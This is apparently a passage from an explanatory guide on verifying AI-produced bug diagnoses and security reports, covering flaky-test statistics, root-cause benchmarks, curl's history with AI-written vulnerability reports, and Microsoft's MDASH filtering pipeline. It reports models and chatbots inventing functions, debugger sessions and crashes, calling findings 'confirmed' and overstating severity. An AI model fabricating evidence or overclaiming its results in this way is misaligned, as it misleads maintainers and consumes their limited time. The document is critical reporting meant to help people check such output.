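If the folder holds 99 files, the diagnosis is wrong even though the lock works. With the lock around the whole function, the two workers take turns, and the program is hardly faster than with one. A colleague who believes the model's explanation might try to regain the speed by locking only the counter line, and thumbnails would go missing again. The better repair is to give each worker its own scratch file. The counter may also need protection, because a program can have both faults.

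### How many clean runs are enough

If a bug appears every time, one run before the change and one after it are usually enough. The thumbnail test passes four times out of five even with the bug, so a few passing runs after the change are weak evidence that the bug is gone.

Suppose that the developer adds the lock and sees ten clean runs. If the lock did nothing, each run would still pass with probability 0.8, and all ten would pass with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Roughly one useless fix in nine would look like a success. (The 11% is the chance of seeing ten clean runs if the fix is useless. The chance that the fix is useless, given ten clean runs, also depends on how plausible the fix was to begin with.)

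To bring that 11% below 1%, the number of clean runs *n* has to satisfy

(1 − p)^n < 0.01, or n > ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p)

where *p* is the failure rate of the unfixed program. For p = 0.2 the right-hand side is 20.6, so the developer needs 21 clean runs. The number grows quickly for rarer failures.

| Failure rate without a fix | Clean runs for less than 5% | Clean runs for less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
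| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |

A short loop does the work:

```
for i in $(seq 21); do pytest -q test_thumbs.py || echo "run $i failed"; done
```

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the failure rate, but an estimate from a few runs can be very wrong. A test that fails in one run out of ten will fail at least twice in ten runs about a quarter of the time, and the developer will then estimate a failure rate of at least one in five. Without any fix, 21 clean runs in a row would still occur 11% of the time. The developer can get a better estimate by first measuring the rate over 50 or 100 runs, on a machine about as busy as the one that will test the fix.

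Huang and colleagues ran each patched kernel 25 times. That is plenty when the crash occurs in one run out of five, but if it occurs in one run out of 20, a useless patch would pass all 25 runs about 28% of the time.

A fix may also make a failure rarer without removing it. *Stupid RCU Tricks*, an article about testing a part of the Linux kernel, describes a bug that appears about once an hour. Without a fix, a ten-hour test would come out clean only 0.005% of the time. If a supposed fix made the bug ten times rarer, the same test would come out clean about 37% of the time. If the lock had cut the thumbnail failures from 20% to 2%, the developer would still see 21 clean runs 65% of the time. Detecting a remaining rate of 2% with the same confidence takes 228 runs.

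It's often easier to make the failure more frequent than to run the test hundreds of times. Slides from LPC, a conference for Linux developers, recommend this for kernel bugs, since making a failure several times as likely reduces the number of runs needed by the same factor. In the thumbnail program, a pause of a few milliseconds just before the rename gives the workers more time to collide. If the failure rate rises to four in five, three clean runs are enough, because an unfixed bug would produce them only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). A pause can also bring out a different bug, so the developer should count the files again to check that the failure is the same.

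Twenty-one clean runs with the model's lock are good evidence that the fix works, but they don't show whether the counter was the cause. The lock covers both the counter and the scratch file, so we would expect clean runs whichever one was the cause, and even a thousand more wouldn't tell us which it was.

With the lock moved to the counter line, the same 21 runs can distinguish between the two explanations. They should all be clean if the model is right, but the chance of that is 0.9% if the scratch file is the cause.

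### How often models name the right cause

The first results on finding root causes were poor. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) collected 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 GB of logs and other measurements, and asked models to find the root cause of each. In January 2025 the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of them. LLM Stats, a tracking site, lists a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9% on *OpenRCA*.

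Newer models do much better on a related test. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 failures from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and its successor, OpenRCA 2.0. For each failure, models had to pick the faulty component from a list that typically held about 29 effective candidates. The best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, working through the coding agent Codex, ranked the right component first in about 87% of cases. The best method without a language model did so in 39%.

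This 87% is not directly comparable with OpenRCA's 11%. OpenRCA gives credit only if every element of the answer is correct, while Bi and colleagues ask for the component alone. They also dropped cases with contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault. Most of their faults were deliberate, which may make them easier to diagnose than natural ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified tests can overstate how well root-cause methods perform.

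One of the 90 cases shows how a diagnosis can mistake a symptom for the cause. In an online shop, the inventory service became unreachable. The shopping-cart service kept calling it and failing, so errors accumulated in the cart service, while inventory reported none because no calls reached it. An agent that followed a fixed procedure never read the logs and blamed the cart. An agent that chose its own queries found 1,291 log lines showing that inventory had refused the cart's connections, then confirmed that inventory's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The refusals matter because traffic would also have dropped if the cart had stopped calling.

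Weaker models were also less consistent. In three passes over the same cases, Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Luna solved about a third of the cases in some passes but not others, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 7% to 8%. Disagreement between runs, like disagreement between two models, is a reason to check the answer.

Scores are lower when models lose credit for naming too many causes. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. A model that misses any true cause of an incident scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its named causes that are correct, so naming the one true cause and one symptom scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard.

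Long investigations did not help much in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to list symptoms as causes. A developer who receives a list of five causes should ask which one could produce the failure on its own, and test that one first.

### From short programs to large systems

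A developer repairing a faulty component has to find which lines are wrong, sometimes among thousands. For short programs, current models have nearly solved this problem. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles. Agents based on three recent models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of them just by reading the code, and did almost as well after the researchers renamed the variables and restructured the loops. The agents had a precise description of what each program should do and knew that it contained exactly one fault, but real bug reports rarely provide either piece of information.

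*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on real bugs in Java libraries, with a failing test to start from. The model's five best guesses included at least one faulty location for 88.4% of the bugs, but all the faulty locations for only 72.1%. It had trouble when the test didn't call the faulty code directly. In one case the test called a parser, and the model kept overlooking the class that configured it.

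The hardest of these tests uses distributed systems, which run on several machines at once. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the reports for 120 real bugs in 11 such systems, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and asked them to mark the blocks of code that caused each failure. Three people had independently marked the correct blocks and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of these blocks and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%. Fewer than half of the blocks that either model marked were correct, so a developer who checked them all would spend much of the time on code that hadn't caused the failure.

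The detail in the bug report made a large difference. Without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function, but 65.6% when it named no relevant code. Reports of the second kind made up more than a third of the set. It therefore helps to collect a stack trace or narrow the failure down to a function before asking a model for a diagnosis.

Jiang and colleagues call the most common problem tunnel vision. One report about ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, was mostly about how the servers vote. The agents often searched only the directory with the voting code and built a coherent explanation from what they found there, but the cause was in a file one directory up. In a sample of 124 runs, only 21% ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened.

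Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the original OpenRCA agent tended to settle on the first anomaly it found and often left files unread. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), some agents confirmed that the connection between services was normal but did not go on to check the routing or the configuration. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) sorted six models' mistakes into 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

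A developer can check for tunnel vision in an agent's log, which lists the files the agent opened and the searches it ran. If the agent read only two files and both appear in its diagnosis, it probably hasn't considered another cause. The developer can then start a new run that excludes the suspected directory and see whether the agent finds an equally good explanation elsewhere.

A model can also name the right cause for bad reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from OpenRCA 2.0 that a large share of correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. It also cites AgentLens, a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed the tests, depending on the model, reached a correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process. The explanation accompanying such a patch may still be wrong. If a diagnosis cites a log line or a return value, the developer should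 check it even after the fix has worked.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how diagnoses affect a repair agent in a trial with six bugs. With a good diagnosis, the agent edited the right code in 50% of its attempts. Without any diagnosis it did so in 11%, and with a poor one it never did. Six bugs are too few for precise figures, but Jaiswal and colleagues likewise found that some models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. So when an experiment refutes a model's explanation, it is safer to start a new chat with only the symptom and the measurements than to continue in the old one, where the model still reads the refuted explanation.

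## False and true vulnerability reports at curl

The sender of a vulnerability report makes claims about which code is at fault and what an attacker could do with that fault. The open-source project curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has received more than a thousand such reports. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, with about thirty billion installations in all. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described on his blog how people using language models first reported invented flaws and then, from about March 2026, so many real ones that the project could hardly handle them.

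In April 2019, curl began paying for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers send reports to software makers. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, published in January 2024, Stenberg reviewed the first 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them, or 15%, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were neither, but they had taken little time because most were obviously bad.

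That post was also his first complaint about reports written with language models. They were just as wrong but looked competent, so the team needed longer to dismiss them. In one case, the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw, somebody reported that the fix had already leaked. The sender had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had mixed up details from older, published fixes. Because the sender mentioned Bard, the team could close the report quickly.

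### A buffer overflow that could not happen

Another report took much of a day. In *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, hackers_ (2024) alleged a flaw in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so both sides can send messages at any time. The user filed the report on December 28, 2023, and curl published it five days later.

In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there and overwrites whatever comes next. The C function `strcpy` can cause one because it copies text without checking whether the destination has room. The user had found a `strcpy` call in `lib/ws.c` that copies a nonce, a random string curl sends when it opens a WebSocket connection. According to the report, an attacker could supply a nonce that was too long and take over the program. The user suggested replacing `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which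 takes a maximum length.

The call to `strcpy` did exist, but an attacker can't supply the string it copies. curl makes the nonce itself from 16 random bytes, which always encode to 24 characters. Just before the copy, the code also checks whether the string fits in the buffer, and stops if it doesn't.

The user could have found this out with any of these checks:

1. Open the cited line and read the whole function around it. The length check comes just before the copy.
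2. Trace the copied value back to where it comes from. The search ends a few lines further up, at curl's own random number generator.
3. Carry out the steps in the report. The second step was to provide an oversized nonce, which is impossible here. The third was to "observe" that the code uses `strcpy` without proper checks, so even a reader who followed all the steps would never have seen a crash.

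Each check takes a few minutes for somebody who reads C. Stenberg spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times, found nothing, and asked exactly where the overflow would happen. The replies contained more made-up claims, and he closed the report that afternoon. He couldn't be certain that a model had written the replies, though one of his readers noticed that one of them began with "Certainly! Let me elaborate".

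In October 2025, aybanda (2025) repeated the claim, reporting the same copy as a buffer overflow. The sender acknowledged the length check but still called the copy unsafe, and said they had used AI and verified all technical details by hand. Two months later, curl banned `strcpy` from its code in favour of a function that requires the size of the destination. In *no strcpy either* (2025), Stenberg mentions as a minor benefit that chatbots can no longer flag it.

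Other reports described code that did not exist. In May 2025, evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, reported a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` and included debugger output. Anyone can search the source code of ngtcp2, the library the name refers to, and confirm in seconds that it has no such function. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzes a similar report without naming it. The function, the debugger session, the register contents and the crash were all made up. A pasted debugger session is therefore no better evidence than the rest of the report, and the recipient has to run the program to see whether it crashes.

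### What a fall from 15% to 5% means

In July 2025, Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of that year's reports so far had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. When he announced the end of the bounty the following January, he put the rate for 2025 below 5%.

Suppose that a false report costs the team *h* hours, and that a share *p* of all reports is confirmed. For every confirmed flaw there are then (1 − p)/p false reports, so

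hours spent on false reports per confirmed flaw = h(1 − p)/p

This is about 5.7h at 15% and 19h at 5%. The time rises faster as the share gets smaller, so a further fall to 4% would add 5h, nearly as much as the total at 15%.

By Stenberg's figures, three or four of the seven people on the security team look at each report for half an hour to three hours each, so *h* is roughly 1.5 to 12 working hours per report. If three people spend an hour each, the team spends 17 hours on false reports for every real flaw at the old rate and 57 hours at the new one. Some team members may have only three hours a week for curl, and a single false report can take up all of that time.

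The formula counts every unconfirmed report as wasted, although some describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. It also doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI. Stenberg classified about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 as AI slop. Without those, the confirmed share would have been about 6%, still far below 15%, so most of the fall came from reports that the team couldn't identify as AI-written. Stenberg suspected that AI was behind many of these too, but called them "human slop" because he couldn't tell. A shortage of flaws in curl probably doesn't explain the fall, since people found dozens more in 2026.

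### Declarations, bans, ridicule and the end of payment

In May 2025 curl began to ask everyone who filed a report whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the text. Willison (2025) quotes Stenberg's warning that those who said yes should expect follow-up questions to test their understanding. Like the disclosure labels on patches, the question depended on honesty and would lose its value once nearly everyone used AI. In the second WebSocket report, the reporter openly disclosed using AI, but the claim was still false.

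The same announcement introduced instant bans for anyone who sent slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next week. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose. Both penalties come after somebody on the team has read the report, so they save no time on it.

Stenberg also keeps a public list of bad reports, which had 21 entries by July 2025. By January 2026 curl was threatening to "ban you and ridicule you in public", as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The threat probably has little effect on people who report under a pseudonym. Stenberg believed that many senders thought they were helping, and it may not deter them either, because somebody who trusts a model's report won't think the warning is about them. The list at least shows other maintainers what invented reports look like.

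Several people proposed a fee that curl would refund for good reports. Stenberg thought this would reduce the number of reports but was hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. One of his readers pointed out that employees who find a flaw at work often can't get their company to pay such a fee, so the project would lose their reports.

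curl's bug bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of more than $1,100 each. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right could therefore expect about $11 for a few minutes of copying and pasting, and would lose nothing if the report was false. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems.

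The number of reports fell soon afterwards, but it is hard to know why, because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In his weekly email of February 12, 2026, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions and that AI slop had already arrived in the new inbox.

On March 1, curl moved its vulnerability reporting from GitHub back to HackerOne, without bringing back bug bounties. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, the team couldn't use GitHub to publish rejected reports, label AI slop for its statistics, or discuss a report without the sender seeing the discussion. GitHub also emailed the full text of confidential reports.

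### From invented reports to too many real ones

After curl returned to HackerOne, the reports became better and more numerous, although Stenberg had thought the slop might come back. In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post from April 2026, he put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the flood. About 43% of the 2026 reports described other real bugs, so nearly six in ten identified a real problem, compared with about a third in the bounty's first years.

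In October, Stenberg (2026) objected in *ignore the slop* to advice to ignore AI-written reports, because doing so would leave real vulnerabilities in place. He wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent, and they often came with good reproducers. Writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's work, but now takes "a prompt or two".

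During the spring, curl received more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026, almost as many as in nearly seven years of the bounty.

With the confirmed share back at 15%, the team again reviews about 5.7 unconfirmed reports for each real flaw. But its members are busier than ever, because their total workload depends on how many reports arrive. At three working hours per report, two reports a week take six hours. In October the project received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. At that rate, a week's reports would take 210 hours, more than five people working full-time could handle.

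Three hours per report is probably too low now. In his October slides, Stenberg puts the time at hours to days, and longer for better reports, which the team can't dismiss at a glance. Each confirmed flaw then needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory. Different people also run the same tools and send the same finding. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Just reviewing them, at half an hour each, would have cost $128,000 in labour.

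Stenberg's wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In July 2026 the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. The pause did not reduce the flow of reports, and the maintainers knew that more would be waiting in August.

The curl project next changed where people report vulnerabilities. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must file it as a public issue on GitHub. Only high and critical flaws still go to HackerOne, where they stay private. Anyone unsure of the severity may also use HackerOne, and the team will tell them where the report belongs.

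| Period | Where to report | Payment | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2026 | HackerOne | Yes | About 15% confirmed up to 2024, below 5% in 2025 |
| February 2026 | GitHub, in private | No | Fewer reports, some still invented |
| March to October 25, 2026, except July | HackerOne | No | Far more reports, mostly accurate |
| Since October 26, 2026 | Public GitHub issues for low and medium severity, HackerOne for high and critical | No | Still many reports, mostly of ordinary bugs |

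Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, so most of the work now happens in public. A maintainer labels each new issue `vuln:ASSESS`, and anyone can comment until the team assigns a severity or `vuln:NONE`, which means an ordinary bug. Attackers can read about these flaws before a fix reaches users, but Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because the team can't keep up otherwise.

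Early results are encouraging. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of November 21, 2026, that none of that week's eight new reports was a vulnerability and that the team could simply relabel them as bugs. Volunteers have also begun to work on the public issues and send fixes. Reports are still arriving, though, and on December 5, 2026, Stenberg wrote that another 25 findings from one scanner would have to wait until after the next release.

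### Why the invented reports stopped

Ending payment probably drove away some people who had sent whatever a chatbot gave them in the hope of a reward. But it can't explain why the number of good reports rose so much, since removing a reward should reduce that number. The move away from HackerOne doesn't explain the change either, because the slop reports didn't resume after curl went back.

In an informal social media poll, maintainers of at least 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Maintainers who were getting a lot of reports had more reason to answer, but curl's decision about its own bounty can't explain the trend at Firefox.

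The senders may also have become more skilled. The first accurate AI-assisted reports came from specialists with good tools in 2025, when other people were still sending invented vulnerabilities and fewer than 5% of reports were real. In August Google's Big Sleep team reported a vulnerability that curl confirmed. In September a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The list led to about 50 fixes and contained few complete false positives. That month Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle also reported a real vulnerability.

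By 2026, most of curl's reports came from people who had never sent the project anything before, and Stenberg thinks anybody with time and some willingness to experiment can now find security problems. This suggests the main cause of the change is better models and the tools built around them. An agent can build curl, run its own reproducer and drop the claim if nothing happens, whereas the chatbots of 2023 only produced text that somebody pasted into a form. But the payments ended within about two months of the change, so curl's figures alone can't show how much of it came from ending them and how much from better models and tools.

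### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and what remained of them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation. After a delay, someone else ran the scan for him, and on May 6 he received the results for 178,000 lines of code.

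The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team spent several hours on them and found that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's API documentation already describes.

These three were wrong in a different way from the WebSocket report. For example, libcurl's manual forbids programs to use the same transfer handle in two threads at once. In a hypothetical report, a model could correctly conclude that a program that does this may crash, and a reproducer would show the crash. But the fault would lie in the program, so curl would have nothing to fix. This is often not clear from the source code, because a library's promises to its users, or the limits on those promises,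 may appear only in its documentation.

The label "confirmed", which Stenberg found "a little amusing", referred to a second look at the code. According to the method description that came with the results, several model runs read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each finding against the source before recording it. That check should catch a nonexistent function or a missed length check, but it is unlikely to catch a finding that describes the code correctly and is wrong about what curl guarantees.

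The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. So the model was reliable about what the code did, but much less reliable about whether a bug affected security. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mostly marketing, because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. He added that those tools had had more easy bugs to find, and that AI analysers are far better than anything before them.

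A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe, and curl had more flaws than the one already confirmed. According to AISLE (2026), which sells a competing tool, his post prompted many more searches. AISLE found six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl announced with its next release. According to the Mythos results, that scan had also found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used another of the company's tools, OSS Scanner, to find a memory error that curl rated high severity, its first at that level since October 2023.

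After that find, curl asked to join the scanner's regular programme. On November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with a reproducer for each. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the last report would have made curl less safe by replacing correct code with code that contained the vulnerability the report described.

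The 45 findings look somewhat worse than the other reports of 2026 by the earlier formula. Only 11% were vulnerabilities, so curl had to assess eight other findings for each confirmed vulnerability, compared with five or six at the spring's rate of about 15%. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, so they were very different from invented reports. The rate also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability, and the project had recently become stricter about low-severity ones.

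The curl team decides whether a bug is a vulnerability by asking whether it could plausibly harm anyone. Models now try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, but often no real program would use that combination. In other cases the fault would appear every time, so any developer who used those options would notice it at once. Human researchers often misjudge this too. The curl team can't know how all its users run the software either, so it judges severity from curl's side and compares each case with earlier ones.

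People who agree about what the code does can still disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In December 2025 curl fixed a mistake in how it compares a server's name with its security certificate. To exploit the mistake, an attacker would have needed privileged local access and a host name that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team classed it as a bug, not a vulnerability. The person who reported it wanted a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, and appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with the team in June 2026. A CVE also creates work for others, because security teams around the world may have to update their software in response.

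The sender can settle some of these questions before filing. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg tells researchers to find out what the software is supposed to do, since a documented problem is probably not a vulnerability. He also asks them to open the report with a few sentences of their own about what is wrong and what harm it could cause. Someone who can't write those sentences doesn't understand the finding well enough to send it. For the WebSocket report, the sender would have had to explain how an attacker could choose a string that curl generates itself.

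## Checking machine findings before they are sent: the GitHub and Microsoft pilot

The curl team had to assess all 45 of the scanner's findings itself. In a pilot they described in November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, did most of this work before sending reports. An AI system scanned six open-source projects and produced thousands of raw findings, which the two companies reduced to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

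A news report from Taiwan, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, did the initial scanning, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers from FORGE Labs, which Microsoft set up for vulnerability research with AI, then checked by hand whether each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers.

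At most one raw finding in twenty became a report. The others include duplicates of real bugs, so they weren't all wrong. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems and shipped 14 of the fixes in a release. The remaining 44 were not necessarily rejected. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time.

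The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. With 16 or 17 reports per project, that is about one hour of work per report if one person checked them, or about seven if the whole team did. A maintainer of the image converter ImageMagick estimated that just reading and understanding a security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. If the six projects had received 2,000 unfiltered findings in total, reading them at half an hour each would have taken 1,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work per project.

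Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that anyone can now find potential flaws by running a model, so the hard part is telling which are real. He thinks outside researchers can't help with this unless the maintainers already trust them. GitHub and Microsoft probably had some of that trust from the start. A stranger who checked findings just as carefully would still have to convince the maintainers, most easily with a reproducer they can run themselves.

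### How MDASH filters its own findings

The system behind the pilot, codenamed MDASH, combines several models and more than 100 specialised agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* divides the system's work into five stages. Suppose MDASH scans a program that reads image files.

1. **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and works out where untrusted data can enter, partly from the history of past changes. Here the data enters through the image file.
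2. **Scan.** Auditor agents read the code and write down suspected faults with their evidence. One of them reports that a function copies as many colours as the file declares into an array with room for 256.
3. **Validate.** Other agents, the debaters, argue for and against the finding. One might object that an earlier function already rejects files with more than 256 colours.
4. **Dedupe.** MDASH merges findings that describe the same fault. If another auditor reported the missing size check, one patch would fix both, so they become one finding.
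5. **Prove.** An agent makes a file that declares 300 colours and runs the program on it. For C and C++ programs it can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't.

The 2023 WebSocket report to curl would probably have failed at the validate stage, and the prove stage would also have stopped it.

Microsoft describes a finding without a proof as "in practice, an entry on a triage backlog". Some findings need special knowledge to prove. Many of the suspected faults that MDASH flagged in a Windows component for log files looked interesting until somebody tried to build a log file that triggered them. The models had too little knowledge of the file format, so Microsoft's engineers wrote an extension with that knowledge built in.

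### Why a crash is better evidence than an argument

Microsoft treats a finding as more credible when an auditor flags a possible fault and a debater running on a different model can't refute it. How much this adds to the finding's credibility depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 findings are real. A debater that rejects 90% of the false findings and 5% of the real ones leaves 80 false and 190 real, so 70% of the remaining findings are real. If a second debater has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, only 8 false findings remain among about 180 real ones, and the share of real findings rises to 96%. But the same misleading comment in the code may mislead both debaters. If the second one rejects only half of the 80 false findings, the share is about 82%. Adding more debaters of the same kind would help even less.

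Running the program avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on any model's analysis of the code. If an earlier function rejects the file with 300 colours, the program prints an error message instead of crashing, even if every debater overlooked that function. A maintainer can also repeat the run in a minute, while checking the debate would require reading the code and the arguments.

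Some faults don't cause a crash. A web application that is missing a permission check keeps running normally. Running a test can still show whether the fault is real if the test specifies the correct behavior, such as returning an error when a logged-out user requests a private page.

GitHub is also working to make findings repeatable. In slides about a separate project, it describes model findings as "sometimes brilliant, sometimes hallucinated" and recommends turning the best ones into queries for CodeQL, its tool for searching code for faulty patterns. A query gives the same result every time, and GitHub can run it on thousands of projects. It can still flag harmless code, but a reviewer can read the query once and see what it looks for. The project had disclosed just over 20 vulnerabilities and was still triaging more than 800 candidates.

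### What Microsoft's own tests measured

Microsoft tested MDASH on a sample device driver in which its engineers had planted 21 vulnerabilities. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. Microsoft uses the driver in job interviews and has never published it, so the models are unlikely to have trained on it. Microsoft also tested MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. MDASH found 96% of the 28 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed in one component over five years, and all seven in the other. Seven is a small sample, and a system that finds only 65% of such bugs would still find all seven about 5% of the time.

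Microsoft also used CyberGym, a public benchmark with 1,507 known vulnerabilities. MDASH scored 88.45% when Microsoft introduced it in May 2026. After improvements to the early stages, it reached 96.5%, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*.

Most of these figures measure how many real bugs the system finds. How many of its reports are false matters more to a maintainer, and only the driver test, a single run on one program, addresses that. CyberGym's tasks also include a description of the vulnerability, so the system is told that there is one to find. The 96.5% counts any crash, even one caused by a different fault than the one in the task.

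The 52 tasks that MDASH missed are informative because Microsoft traced each one to a stage.

| Stage | Missed tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | No agent identified the bug |
| Validate | 10 | The debaters rejected a real bug as a false positive |
| Prove | 34 | No agent could produce a working reproducer |

A filter can also throw out real bugs. In one of the ten cases, the scan stage correctly flagged that a program might use a piece of memory after releasing it, but described only a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The debaters found no code that did so and dropped the finding. When Microsoft repeated the task with GPT-5.5, the model identified the line that calls the cleanup function and the pointer that this function frees, so the debaters could check a specific path through the code.

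A developer can do the same in a chat. If a model warns that something "could" leak or overflow, the developer should ask for the line where it happens and the sequence of calls that leads there. An answer with line numbers may still be wrong, but the developer can check it in minutes, whereas a vague warning is hard to confirm or refute.

The prove stage accounts for two thirds of the misses, and Microsoft says it is also the main bottleneck in real work. Some programs accept only complicated input files, such as fonts or compressed video, and an agent may run out of time before it produces a valid one. A missing reproducer is therefore weak evidence that a bug isn't real. Newer models helped somewhat, producing a crash in 19 to 23 of the 52 tasks, depending on the model.

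In other cases the agents crashed their own copy of the program but not the benchmark's, because they had built theirs with different settings or tested the wrong part of the program. Anyone who sends a reproducer should include the exact version and build commands, and test the reproducer on a fresh copy first.

### What a crash cannot decide

A reproducer shows that a certain input makes a certain build of a program fail, but not that the program was supposed to handle that input. Suppose the reproducer for the image reader calls the copying function directly with 300 colours, although every real caller limits the number to 256. AddressSanitizer will correctly report an overflow, but no image file can cause it. The first check is whether the reproducer goes through the program's public interface, as a user or a file would, and the second is whether the documentation forbids what it does.

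Severity is a separate judgement. OSS Scanner rated one of its 45 findings for curl as medium and the other 44 as low. The team lowered the medium one to low, and Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 13 of 27 severity ratings for findings from Anthropic's Mythos model were too high.

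Running the code also can't show whether a bug affects anyone. Stenberg notes that users report problems they have run into, while AI tools tend to report problems that no user ever had.

Because of these judgements, a scanner's accuracy depends on whether any real bug counts as a correct finding or only a vulnerability does. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, raises a similar problem. Anthropic put its rate of true positives at 94.2%, but it had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419 others, and VulnCheck questions how the rate accounts for them.

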